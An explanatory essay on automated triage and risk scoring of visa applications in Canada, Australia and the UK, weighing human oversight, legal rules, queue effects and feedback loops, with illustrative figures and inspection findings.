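One compromise would show officers the facts that the system used but not its conclusion. IRCC's triage tools already create case notes from information in the department's files. Such notes could let an officer spot a missing visa without learning Leyla's tier, as long as they were neutral and the choice of facts did not give the tier away. Hiding the triage result would not remove the risk flags that officers may also see in Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool for processing applications in bulk, where colleagues have set them up.

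### What the peer reviewers examined

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visitor visa model in 2018. Das and colleagues report that its reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised the decision tree for its transparency. The reviewers also thought good documentation and IRCC's choice of software would make the work easy to reproduce, although they found the software stable rather than flexible.

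The reviewers examined *class imbalance* in the training data, where refusals made up a relatively small share of past decisions. If 85% of past applicants had succeeded, a model that approved everybody would be right 85% of the time but useless for sorting. The reviewers also discussed *under-sampling*, which leaves some approved cases out of the training data so that the model has to learn what distinguishes refusals.

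The remedy distorts the percentages that an approval rule depends on. A leaf with 960 approvals and 40 refusals has an approval rate of 96%. If analysts keep all the refusals but only a quarter of the approvals, it has 240 approvals and 40 refusals, and the rate drops to 86%. Analysts therefore need to test the finished rules on a sample with the real mix of cases before deciding which leaves are safe to approve. The review also covered this validation sampling.

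The reviewers endorsed retraining the model every three months and advised IRCC to monitor the settings it used. Frequent retraining keeps the rules current as applicants and their reasons for applying change. But if the new training data include applications whose eligibility the system approved by itself, the model would learn partly from its own decisions, and an early mistake could count as evidence that the rule was right. The files that IRCC redirects to officers help because they supply fresh human judgments about the sort of applicant the system clears.

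The Council also recommended experiments with more complex models, including support vector machines, neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. IRCC stayed with single decision trees because the alternatives would have been harder to explain. It may have given up some accuracy, and a more accurate model might clear more people who deserve it. But a lawyer or migration officer reviewing the rules can follow each one from the first question to the final outcome and object to any they think is wrong.

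But those reviewers benefit most. Blinding prevents the officer who handles Leyla's case from seeing the rules, and IRCC keeps them internal to prevent fraud, so Leyla can't see them either. The two people who know most about her circumstances therefore can't use the quality for which IRCC chose the model.

The review also provides little evidence on whether blinding works, because it dealt mainly with modelling methods rather than with how officers decide. IRCC acknowledges in the public record accompanying its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review predates the federal rules on automated decisions and does not cover everything in them. In 2018 the system was a pilot in two countries. The Open Government Portal dates the assessment to 21 January 2022, three days before IRCC announced that the triage would cover the whole world. A method that suited Chinese applications in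 2018 may well suit those from other countries, but the reviewers could not have checked the rules that IRCC now applies to them.

### What the Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires

Those federal rules are the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019 by the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. A department must complete an impact assessment before using a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers determine which of four levels a system is assigned. The visitor visa triage was rated level 2, which covers moderate effects that are likely to be short and reversible.

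In that assessment, IRCC rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". According to Das and colleagues, IRCC justified the rating partly on the grounds that the system only sorts and approves. This assumes that the sorting does not harm applicants left for an officer, which critics dispute. The form gave IRCC little room to argue the point, since only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer.

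The Directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (June 2025) includes triage by complexity in its examples of covered systems, provided a machine defines the criteria. Simple systems can also be covered if they rely on rules that people wrote from experience and judgment.

That fits awkwardly with some of IRCC's own classifications. The department uses rules written by officers to sort study permit applications by complexity, but it lists an impact assessment for this tool as "not required" because, it says, such tools neither make nor recommend a decision. The tool may also be exempt because the Directive doesn't cover systems built before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. The electronic travel authorisation has no impact assessment for a similar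 reason.

The current version of the Directive dates from 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says that the revision made systems more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The table compares the level 2 rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, with the draft revision in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft shows what officials wanted to change, but the Treasury Board may have adopted different wording.

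| Subject | 2023 text, level 2 | November 2024 draft, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | At least one qualified expert, with a public review or summary | The same, and the expert also reviews the impact assessment |
| Human role | Software may decide without direct human involvement | The same, but people must help check quality and be able to override |
| Overrides | No separate duty to record them | The department records them and uses them to find and correct faults |
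| Staff preparation | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Training for each role on using and explaining the system |
| Permission to operate | None | An assistant deputy minister approves |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also requires peer review from level 2 upwards. Das and colleagues (2026) add recourse for applicants, bias testing and quarterly reviews to the measures required at level 2. IRCC reports that it tests for bias and logs overrides, but many of the documents behind those statements are not public.

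The draft would also have given refused applicants more information. At level 2 and above, a department would have had to explain the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. If IRCC hid the output from officers, it could answer the question of how they used it by saying they had not seen it. Explaining the main factors would be harder to reconcile with keeping the rules secret.

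Neither text reserves refusals for an officer at level 2. A person has to make the final decision only at levels 3 and 4. The promise that only an officer can refuse a visitor visa therefore comes from IRCC's own design, not from the Directive's level 2 rules. IRCC could not drop that promise without a new impact assessment, because a change in what the system does requires one. If the department answered that the software would now refuse people, the system might rise to level 3, where an officer would have to make the final decision.

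## The case against relying on officers as the safeguard

Giving officers the last word on refusals protects applicants only when officers notice that the software is wrong. Some critics doubt that they do, and want governments to restrict the software or stop scoring migrants. Others share the doubt but would let well-tested software decide more cases, and let anyone who thinks it made a mistake appeal. The strength of both positions depends a lot on how well officers decide whom to refuse without a score.

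### Green's objections to human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings, including the GDPR and an earlier version of Canada's directive. He defines oversight as a person's judgment on a particular case when the software produces its result. The documents take three approaches to oversight, and he thinks each one fails.

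| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions that software makes alone | 20 | An agency can comply by adding a token human step |
| Discretion for an official to depart from the software | 14 | People tend to depart from it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

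The evidence comes from courts, police forces and laboratories rather than visa offices. In London, police officers judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a risk tool and detained defendants it had recommended for release. These overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because a judge may fear a wrongful release more than the tool's designers did. But that fear doesn't explain as easily why judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also cites a contrary case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their tool's errors.

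He thinks the task itself is close to impossible. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This is a good argument about learned scores, but it is weaker for database hits, which an officer can check against the passport.

Green's other objection is that a human check makes a poor tool look safe and moves the blame to whoever operates it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, two of whom faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Leyla's officer could be blamed in a similar way. An appeal would examine the officer's reasons for the refusal, but nobody would ask why the consulate had bought the model or set its threshold at 60.

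Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score that never changes a decision is useless, and that one that does change decisions raises all the court's worries about accuracy. Defenders of visa triage can answer that sorting files may save time without changing any decision, but they would have to show that it changes none.

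### Proof before launch

Green wants an agency to justify each tool in writing before using it, and to show that the people who will oversee it can do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He doesn't want to remove people from the process or ban all government software.

The agency would first ask whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the software was. If not, the software's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the software has performed in tests. Checking whether a passport number is on a list of stolen documents needs little discretion, so reliable software could do most of it. Judging whether Leyla will return home for her job and family needs much more, so Green would leave that decision to people unless research showed that the software improved their judgment.

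That research would start with experiments on members of the public, move on to officers, and continue as monitoring after launch. Suppose officers working alone decide 80% of test files correctly, the software alone 85%, and officers who see its output 82%. Officers are then more accurate with the software than without it, but less accurate than the software alone. An agency that only compared officers with and without the software would miss that second result.

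Visa authorities would struggle to run such a test, because nobody knows whether the people they refused would have gone home. They could still put another person's overstay record in some practice files and count how many officers notice. None of the policies in Green's survey required a test of people and software together before launch. Canada's 2018 peer review didn't provide one either.

Green's local model for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's consent before using it. National agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and answer them. Public approval suits a city whose residents are the people under surveillance, but most visa applicants live abroad and can't vote. A legislature could therefore approve a tool that treats them badly without losing support. Residents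 with relatives abroad could object on their behalf, but there may be few of them.

### Ending risk scores for individual migrants

Some campaigners for migrants' rights want authorities to stop scoring individual migrants for risk, rather than leave the matter to a test or a vote. Green doesn't propose this ban, but he accepts that some uses of software need to be banned. He argues that even perfect oversight could not repair a tool that violates rights or expands surveillance, and that it would make the tool harder to oppose. He reports that 62 civil society groups asked for "red lines" before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal classed most of the uses they had singled out as high-risk instead of banning them.

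Leyla's score illustrates the campaigners' case. Other people's overstays count against her, and would still do so if the score were more accurate. The score may also repeat any inequality in past enforcement. *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Guirguis, 2026), a law student's article on asylum in the United States, quotes a warning from the campaign group Access Now that such systems may "misinterpret cultural signifiers". That danger seems greater for software that interprets speech or behaviour than for a model that uses an age and a job title.

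A ban would have to define what counts as scoring a person. Matching Leyla's passport against a list of stolen documents would presumably remain legal, as would forecasting how many officers a consulate needs in July. But Canada's machine-made approval rules do make predictions about individuals. If the ban covered those rules, routine applicants would again have to wait for an officer. If it covered only unfavourable scores, officers could still treat a missing approval as a bad sign.

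The harder objection is that officers also make predictions. The law requires Leyla's officer to judge whether she will leave on time, and without a score the officer may rely on memories of other applicants from the same city. An auditor can inspect a written rule more easily than a memory. Campaigners can answer that a faulty model affects every consulate that uses it, rather than only the files of one prejudiced officer.

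Authorities could avoid both by choosing people for extra checks at random. With the overstay rates invented earlier, 100 random checks would reach one future overstayer on average, compared with eight among 100 people who fit the risk indicator. Someone who thinks group profiling is wrong in itself has more reason to accept this lower rate than someone who objects only to inaccurate profiling.

### Automated decisions with an appeal

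Doubts about officers can also lead to more automation. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for a general right to have a person decide one's case: the accuracy of decisions, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right, and proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

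Huq argues that people already take part in automated decisions by choosing the data and designing the model, and that only the timing of their involvement differs. He also warns that going back to human judgment can make results worse. Under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was good at finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found them far less often. The comparison with visas is imperfect, because a crew can dig up a pipe and see whether the prediction was right.

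In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese defends Huq's approach. He wants governments to compare the results of people and software, and to test and audit the software repeatedly. He expects that some people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision, especially where officials treat them carelessly or keep them waiting for years. He quotes Huq's point that a hurried official's judgment can itself be humiliating. That could apply to an applicant who has to explain her savings and marriage plans through a glass screen.

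Huq still would not let software decide where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgment. His own test would therefore leave a person to decide whether someone with an entry ban deserves a visa on humanitarian grounds, because that can't be measured the way an admitted visitor's overstay can.

Supporters of automation disagree about whether letting people appeal a software decision to a person is a good safeguard. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* imagines wealthy parents appealing low grades that their children deserved. If the people who hear the appeals give in too easily, errors increase. The essay therefore argues for reviewing the whole tool, as Huq does. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions.

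Counting errors alone makes appeals look worse than they are. Suppose appeals overturn 18 wrongful visa refusals and 20 correct ones, raising the total number of errors by two. If a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful as a wrongful approval, the appeals have still prevented 72 units of harm and caused only 20.

An audit might also find that a tool is accurate on average while leaving a particular person with the wrong answer. Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a chance of housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake.

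Those who want automation with appeals also have to explain why a person who is poor at checking software in the initial decision would be better at it on appeal. The legal scholar Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that officials who hold hearings tend to presume the computer is infallible. An appeal can still be the better check if the applicant brings new evidence and the official has time to read it, but otherwise it has the same weakness it is meant to correct.

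Other scholars would not settle the question by comparing accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the faults of human decisions do not show that software will do better, because judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) goes further, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation predicts they would gain. On that view, an applicant could insist on an officer even if the officer was slightly less accurate than the software.

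### What Australian law permits

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act has provided a legal basis for computer-made visa decisions since 2001, according to *Computer says no*, an article in the lawyers' magazine *LSJ*. The immigration department summarised section 495A(1) in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) as allowing the minister to use computer programs "for any purposes for which the Minister may, or must" make a decision under migration law. Refusing a visa is one of those decisions, and the summary contains no exception for it, so on that wording the power extends to refusals.

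The Department of Home Affairs uses the power more cautiously. In The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*, the department said computers had helped assess visa applications for more than 20 years and had granted some visas, including student visas, but that an officer made every decision to refuse. As with Canadian visitor visas, this assurance depends on the department's own practice.

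The promise also covers only refusals, but visas can be cancelled too. A man known as Mr D had won a challenge to the refusal of his protection visa, but the department's systems recorded that he had lost. According to The Indian Sun's *Ombudsman calls for safeguards after unlawful visa cancellation* (2025), the false record triggered an automated process that cancelled the bridging visa on which he was living and working in Australia. He had to stop work, and his family went without income for two months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated his complaint, urges agencies in *What if the computer is wrong?* to check an automated output whenever there is a serious question about it.

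Mr D's case weakens the argument for trusting well-tested software. The process may have done what its designers intended with the information it received, so testing the process alone might not have revealed the danger. Someone who read the court's decision before cancelling the visa would have had a good chance of preventing the harm.

Australian drafting policy addresses Green's complaint about blame. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) requires a new law that authorises automated decisions to name, by position, a person who is taken to have made them, usually the minister or a senior official such as the agency head. A front-line officer therefore can't become the scapegoat, but the person legally responsible will probably never see the file.

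Most people who apply for a visa from within Australia can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review a refusal, and the tribunal can change the decision, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Disagreement with a visa decision made by the Department of Home Affairs*. But the tribunal can't review every visa decision, so the appeal system is not enough to justify automating all of them.

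An Australian Senate committee asked the home affairs minister for an assurance that a proposed tool would not fully automate discretionary decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*. The committee feared that fixed criteria would replace judgment on the merits of each case. Outsiders may also find it hard to check what agencies do. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, found in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that 17% of the agencies it reviewed disclosed automated decision-making in their published information. Another 9% probably used it without disclosing it there.

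### How good officers' refusals are

The case for automating refusals is much weaker if officers refuse people carefully and consistently. Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from the British border, in the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026). Officers at passport desks can see watchlists and visa records, but the inspection was not about a scoring tool. In 53% of the refusals with a recorded reason, officers were not satisfied that the passenger was a genuine visitor, a judgment close to the one Leyla's officer had to make.

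Inspectors drew 100 files at random from 9,271 refusal records covering the first half of 2025. Every file named the officers who refused entry and authorised the refusal, and a manager of the right rank had approved each one. But in 25 files, inspectors could not find a clear argument that weighed the points for and against the passenger. Case notes were missing from 12 of these and too thin in the other 13. Separately, 12 refusal notices contained obvious errors. Only two files recorded that a manager had later reviewed the case.

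None of the 100 refusals was obviously wrong, and the inspectors concluded that there was no evidence of inappropriate refusals. But they had not set out to test whether each decision was correct, and mistakes are hard to detect in a file without notes. The sample is also too small to rule out a rate of obvious mistakes as high as about 3%, or nearly 280 of the 9,271. Eleven of the files concerned people whom officials caught trying to enter secretly, and refusing them involves almost no judgment. The inspection is therefore better evidence of how officers record their decisions than of how often they are right.

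The staff survey helps explain the poor records. Of the 520 respondents, 56% said their foundation course had not given them the skills for refusal work, and 42% said the guidance was hard to find. About two-thirds had received no feedback on their refusals in the previous six months, and officers who never learn which of their refusals were mistaken have little chance to improve.

Managers also pressed some officers to admit passengers the officers wanted to question further, because senior staff gave more attention to long queues than to refusals. This complicates the earlier suggestion that officers protect themselves by refusing when in doubt. An officer's incentives can push her towards admission at a crowded airport and towards refusal in a consulate with no queue.

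Practice varied between ports as well, and the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration blamed a lack of national standards. The inspection did not measure how often two officers would disagree about the same passenger. Guirguis writes that two officers can reach entirely different conclusions from the same evidence, and cites a study. By his description, the study explains the complexities of asylum law and the difficulties migrants face, so it is weak support for a claim about how often officers disagree.

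Authorities could measure this by assigning similar files to officers at random. If one officer refused 20% of a large batch and another refused 35%, at least 15 in every 100 applicants would have received a different decision from the other officer. The true share could be higher, because even officers with equal refusal rates may refuse different people. A simple comparison of refusal rates no longer works once software sends riskier files to particular officers.

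Software would treat identical files alike. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, lists greater consistency among the benefits of good design. But a consistent model can be wrong about the same kind of person every time. When officers are inconsistent, an applicant wrongly refused by one may get her visa from another on her second attempt.

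### Improving the human check

Those who want officers to make every refusal decision can accept most of this criticism. They say that if the human check is weak, governments should give officers the time, training and authority to do it properly.

The British inspection gives them some support. The inspectors recommended national standards and better training, and saw questioning as one of the few ways to find risks that do not show up in advance data. In its own analysis, the Home Office concluded that electronic travel authorisations would probably do little to detect known threats and might make unknown ones harder to identify. Ian Hopper, a retired American consular officer writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, also thinks that visa decisions depend on human intentions that AI can't assess. He cites, among other evidence, an experiment in which GPT-4 judged war crimes cases and gave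 little weight to defendants' explanations. That model dates from 2023 and was not built to assess visas, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

Careful examination is expensive because it takes officers' time. An officer with seven hours for casework can decide 140 files at three minutes each, but only 21 at 20 minutes each. A consulate that gave every file the longer examination would need nearly seven times as many officers. Governments often buy software to avoid hiring more staff, so they have a reason to praise human judgment without paying for the time it requires. Reserving the longer examination for possible refusals would cost less, but it would work as a safeguard only if the officer had not already made up her mind about those files.

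Training has limits too. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the software. He is more hopeful about changes to the procedure, such as asking officers for a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion.

Authority means that an officer can reject an output, ask for more evidence and take longer over a difficult case without being penalised. Some of the rules described earlier prevent this. For example, an ETIAS officer must refuse an application if another member state gives a negative opinion, and more training would not change that.

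The Home Office also has a poor record of keeping promises to improve the check. In 2017, inspectors told Border Force to ensure officers at Gatwick Airport kept accurate and complete records of their decisions. The Home Office introduced new procedures and closed the recommendation, yet the 2026 inspection found files across the country with no case notes. Green's proposal would put pressure on the agency earlier, because it would have to show that its officers could oversee a new tool before using it.

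## Whether sorting applications into queues already decides them

An officer who is good at checking software still works on the files sent to her queue, with the time and instructions that managers set for them. Sorting decides an application in practice, though not in law, when the same papers would have had a different result in another queue. This is hard to observe because each application normally goes through only one queue.

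With a higher threshold, Leyla's Schengen application would have gone to the general queue, where an officer might have spent six minutes on it, accepted the letter confirming her salary and approved the visa. In the small queue, a more senior officer has 17 minutes, expects to find problems and notices that the letter doesn't mention whether Leyla's job will still be open. Both officers could defend their decisions without having seen the score.

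Extra time and checks can also help an applicant, for example when a bank removes a doubt by confirming a statement. But the doubt remains if the bank never replies, and waiting for the reply can make the applicant miss the trip even if the officer then approves the visa.

### One queue in numbers

A hypothetical system refers some applications to officers and approves the rest automatically. Of 100,000 applications, 2,000 should be refused. The system refers 80% of those and 10% of the other 98,000.

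| | Merit refusal | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to an officer | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Approved automatically | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A referral is evidence here, because a referred application is seven times as likely to merit refusal as one picked at random (14% against 2%). But officers should still approve 86% of the queue, so an officer who assumes a referred applicant is a bad risk will be wrong about six times in seven. Another 400 applications that merit refusal pass without an officer seeing them.

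If officers refuse 2% of the queued applications that should be granted, 196 people are wrongly denied a visa. At 6%, the number is 588. The software refers the same people in both cases and refuses nobody. The additional 392 refusals are the officers' mistakes, but they affect only people the software referred.

Applicants as a whole are still better off with the queue in this example. If officers read all 100,000 files and wrongly refused 1% of the sound ones, they would wrongly refuse 980 people, compared with 588 under the queue. But the 9,800 sound applicants whom the system refers would do much better without it, because only 98 of them would be wrongly refused. A queue can reduce the total number of wrongful refusals while concentrating them on a smaller group of applicants, who may share a nationality or a home town.

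### How one year's refusals shape the next year's queue

Suppose two cities each send 10,000 applications, and 200 from each should be refused. A rule refers every application from the first city to officers and none from the second. Officers catch all 200 bad applications from the first city and wrongly refuse 6% of its 9,800 sound ones. The records show 788 refusals from the first city, a rate of 7.9%, and none from the second. A model that learns from these records will treat the first city as risky and the second as safe, so it will keep referring applicants from the first city.

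Even if officers made no mistakes, the records would show a refusal rate of 2% for the first city and zero for the second, because nobody examined the second city's files. Every round of retraining on these records would seem to confirm the original rule.

One remedy is to train the model on what travellers did instead of what officers decided. The second city's 200 bad applicants would show up in the border records when they overstayed, if the records were good enough. People whom officers refused would still be missing from the data. Another remedy is to send officers a random sample of the files that the rule would have passed, much as IRCC redirects some of its routine files. A sample of 500 from the second city would contain about 10 that merited refusal, enough to show that the city's rate was not zero.

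A mistaken refusal can also affect a person's later applications. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Bolt (2017), then the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes a delivery driver living in Israel whose employer had offered him and his family a trip to the UK. The employer confirmed everything in the application when the visa service contacted it, but the officer refused the application for lack of evidence. The Home Office reversed the refusal after inspectors objected, but too late for the trip. The employer then declined to pay for another trip, so the Home Office refused the driver again. Bolt noted that the refusal on the driver's record might count against him in future.

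### The British traffic lights

The Home Office began sorting visa applications into colour-coded categories in 2015. Its streaming tool first used a decision tree of yes-or-no questions and data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes a later version that gave points for factors including nationality, age, reason for travel and travel history. Local risk profiles could add the applicant's occupation or sponsor.

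The colour affected how much time an officer spent on the file, what records she kept and when she needed a manager's permission. The table shows the arrangements for visit visas at the Croydon decision centre, as Bolt reported them in 2017. The approval rates cover January and February of that year.

| Colour | Decisions expected per day | Visas approved | Result that departed from the colour | Papers to keep after an approval |
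|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (low risk) | 75 | 96.4% | Refusal | None |
| Amber (medium risk) | 35 | 81.1% | None named | Copies of relevant documents |
| Red (high risk) | 25 | 48.6% | Approval | Copies of relevant documents |

In a seven-hour day, these targets allowed under six minutes for a green file and about 17 for a red one. Officers could work faster than this. In Istanbul, which had similar targets, they averaged 137 decisions a day during a busy period in late 2016, or just over three minutes per file across all colours.

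The review rules made some decisions easier to reach than others. An officer needed a manager's agreement, which could be spoken, to approve a red application, but the rating did not require agreement for a refusal. For green applications the rule was reversed, so a manager reviewed the case before a low-risk applicant was refused. Applicants with a sound case but a red rating most needed that second look, yet they had no equivalent protection.

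Managers were also short of time for the reviews. Over the two months, Croydon's officers refused a green application or approved a red one more than 3,600 times. The centre had five managers to check these decisions, or about 720 each. Nobody had to review green approvals or red refusals, except as part of general quality checks.

Bolt warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". He was concerned about *confirmation bias*, in which an officer looks for evidence that supports the rating and gives too little weight to evidence against it. Staff told inspectors that the colour was only a guide. But when inspectors later disputed individual decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them.

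The files added to his concern. In 13 approval notes from Croydon, officers had used standard wording to record the colour and state that they were satisfied with the applicant's circumstances, without saying what those circumstances were. One amber file recorded that an officer had completed a second level of checks, but the Home Office admitted that nobody had carried them out.

### Whether the colour settled the result

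Red files made up 27% of Croydon's visit applications in those two months and 74% of its refusals. That gap can't show whether the colour influenced officers, because it could come from an accurate tool whose ratings officers never saw or from an inaccurate tool that officers trusted too much.

Decisions on settlement applications, from people who wanted to live in the UK, are some evidence that officers did not simply follow the colour rating. Over the same period, Croydon approved 72% of red applications but only 62.5% of amber ones. Either the officers used their own judgement or the tool rated these cases poorly, or both.

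The Home Office strongly disputed the 2017 warning, and Bolt's later inspection partly supported the department. Bolt was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red-rated applications. He watched one officer approve two linked red files after examining the evidence, and staff told him that 55% of red-rated African visitor applications succeeded. An internal review of Indian applications in 2018 had found a success rate of 65%.

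He was less sure about applications rated green. Officers approved 99.5% of the African visitor applications in this group, had high daily targets, and managers checked little of their work, so it was unclear whether they were considering each case on its merits. Internal guidance was inconsistent. It told centres not to set expected approval rates for each colour because these might cause unconscious bias, but under the review rules green cases "should normally fall to be issued".

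So if the tool was deciding cases, it was probably deciding approvals more than refusals. But a refused applicant may still have lost out because of the rating. If officers approve a weak application with a green rating in six minutes and refuse an equally weak one with a red rating, the rating has made the difference, even though the refusal may be correct.

The Home Office had a good opportunity to measure how the colour ratings affected decisions. Staff in Croydon told inspectors in 2017 that temporarily deleting one question had turned some normally green applications amber. Analysts could have compared the approval rate for those files with that of similar files from the weeks before. Any large difference would have come from the colour, because the applicants were much the same. Bolt mentions only that the change created extra work.

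### From risk to complexity

In early 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the streaming tool in court. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports that they argued the tool discriminated unlawfully on grounds of race and contained feedback loops that could lead to more discrimination. The Home Office's standard "building blocks" for streaming had included approval rates and previous refusals. The department withdrew the tool in August 2020 as part of its response, so no court ruled on whether the loops existed.

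At first, staff replaced the colours with four questions about each applicant:

- Has she travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in the European Economic Area or the Schengen area, in the past five years?
- Will the trip cost her no more than 10% of her annual income?
- Has she, or whoever is paying, been in work for the past two years?
- Will she stay for less than a month?

Three favourable answers made an application "non-complex", and a junior officer handled it. Any other application was "complex" and went to an officer one grade higher.

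If Leyla applied to spend two weeks in Manchester, she would pass on employment and length of stay but fail on travel history, so her queue would depend on the cost of the trip. If she earns the equivalent of £10,000 a year, a £900 trip makes her application non-complex and a £1,100 trip makes it complex. Booking her flight late could raise the cost enough to change which officer reads her file.

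Nationality returned as a factor in sorting applications in October 2021. Under equality law, a minister can authorise officials to examine some nationalities more strictly, which would otherwise be unlawful discrimination. In November 2021, the Home Office introduced a partly automated database, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which combines questions about the applicant with risk profiles. By the end of 2022, it had 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to the complex queue.

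One profile covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre. About 6% of the people who fitted it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. Neal's inspectors asked how the profile addressed that risk when it didn't require any specific check. The Home Office replied that sending the files to a more senior officer "is additional scrutiny", so by its own account the queue affects how closely an application is examined as well as who examines it.

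### What inspectors found in 2023

Managers thought the new labels influenced decisions less than the colours had. One told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". Officers in the complex queue said they didn't look at the CARS result, and inspectors who watched them work saw nothing to contradict this.

Neal's inspectors also examined 100 files. The system had routed 96 of them correctly. In 81 of the 100, inspectors found no sign that routing had influenced the decision. In each of the other 19, the officer had written that they took the routing into account, but staff explained that this was a standard sentence. The Home Office said it needed the sentence to show that an officer of the right grade had decided the case.

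These findings ease the concern that officers consciously follow a label, but they are much weaker evidence about other ways a queue can affect the result. Case notes don't show how the same file would have been decided in another queue, and several differences between the queues remained.

The queues still had different targets, 40 to 50 decisions a day for junior officers and 25 for senior ones. Junior officers described their choice as approving the visa or passing the file up to the complex queue. In practice, officers were unlikely to refuse a non-complex applicant unless her file moved to the complex queue. Junior officers also had a reason to approve, because files they passed up didn't count towards their daily targets.

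Delay was the easiest effect to measure. Neal's inspectors followed more than 6,000 applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022.

| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 92% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 30% |

Everyone on the standard service had paid the same fee. Difficult cases take longer, but some of the delay came from shortages of senior staff, which had nothing to do with the applicants. The Home Office's equality assessments had predicted a minimal effect on service, and inspectors did not think this prediction was reasonable.

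The order of checks could also favour refusal. For one nationality, the official policy was to send files for extra checks before an officer considered them. A manager told inspectors that this created too much work, so officers now read the files first. They could refuse an application without the checks, but sent the file for checking if they wanted to approve it. An officer might therefore refuse an applicant whose employer or bank would have backed up her story if asked.

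Some applicants went to the wrong queue because of how staff entered their information. Staff typed details such as income into the system, at a target of 50 to 70 applications a day, and one said they looked only for "trigger words". A team leader in Liverpool had told staff to leave out income from investments, friends and family. An applicant who relied on such income could then fail the test of whether she could afford the trip.

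Other staff added their own rules. At one centre, they ignored non-complex ratings from certain application centres and sent the files to senior officers. Neal's inspection team also learned that staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and it could not establish a legal basis for this. Changing the software would not have removed either practice.

The new system also kept a feedback loop. The Home Office bases its list of nationalities for stricter examination on asylum claims and on refusals for deception, such as forged documents. A forged bank statement is firmer evidence than an officer's doubt about whether someone will go home, so this loop is narrower than one that uses every refusal. But officers can find forgeries only in the documents they check. In one week, Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 forgeries in files that CARS had sent it, and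 refusals for forgery can help keep a nationality on the list.

### The system in 2026

CARS has since grown from a few dozen risk profiles for visit visas at the end of 2022 to more than 200 by June 2025, according to *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026). Yet the share of applications in the complex queue seems to have fallen, from 42% on the day that Neal's inspectors studied to 21% between January 2024 and June 2025. The queue still received 896,185 applications in that later period.

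The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool. Inspectors agreed that CARS made work more efficient but found that routing affects how closely officers examine an application. They also called for more openness, since people would inevitably mistrust a system with secret profiles.

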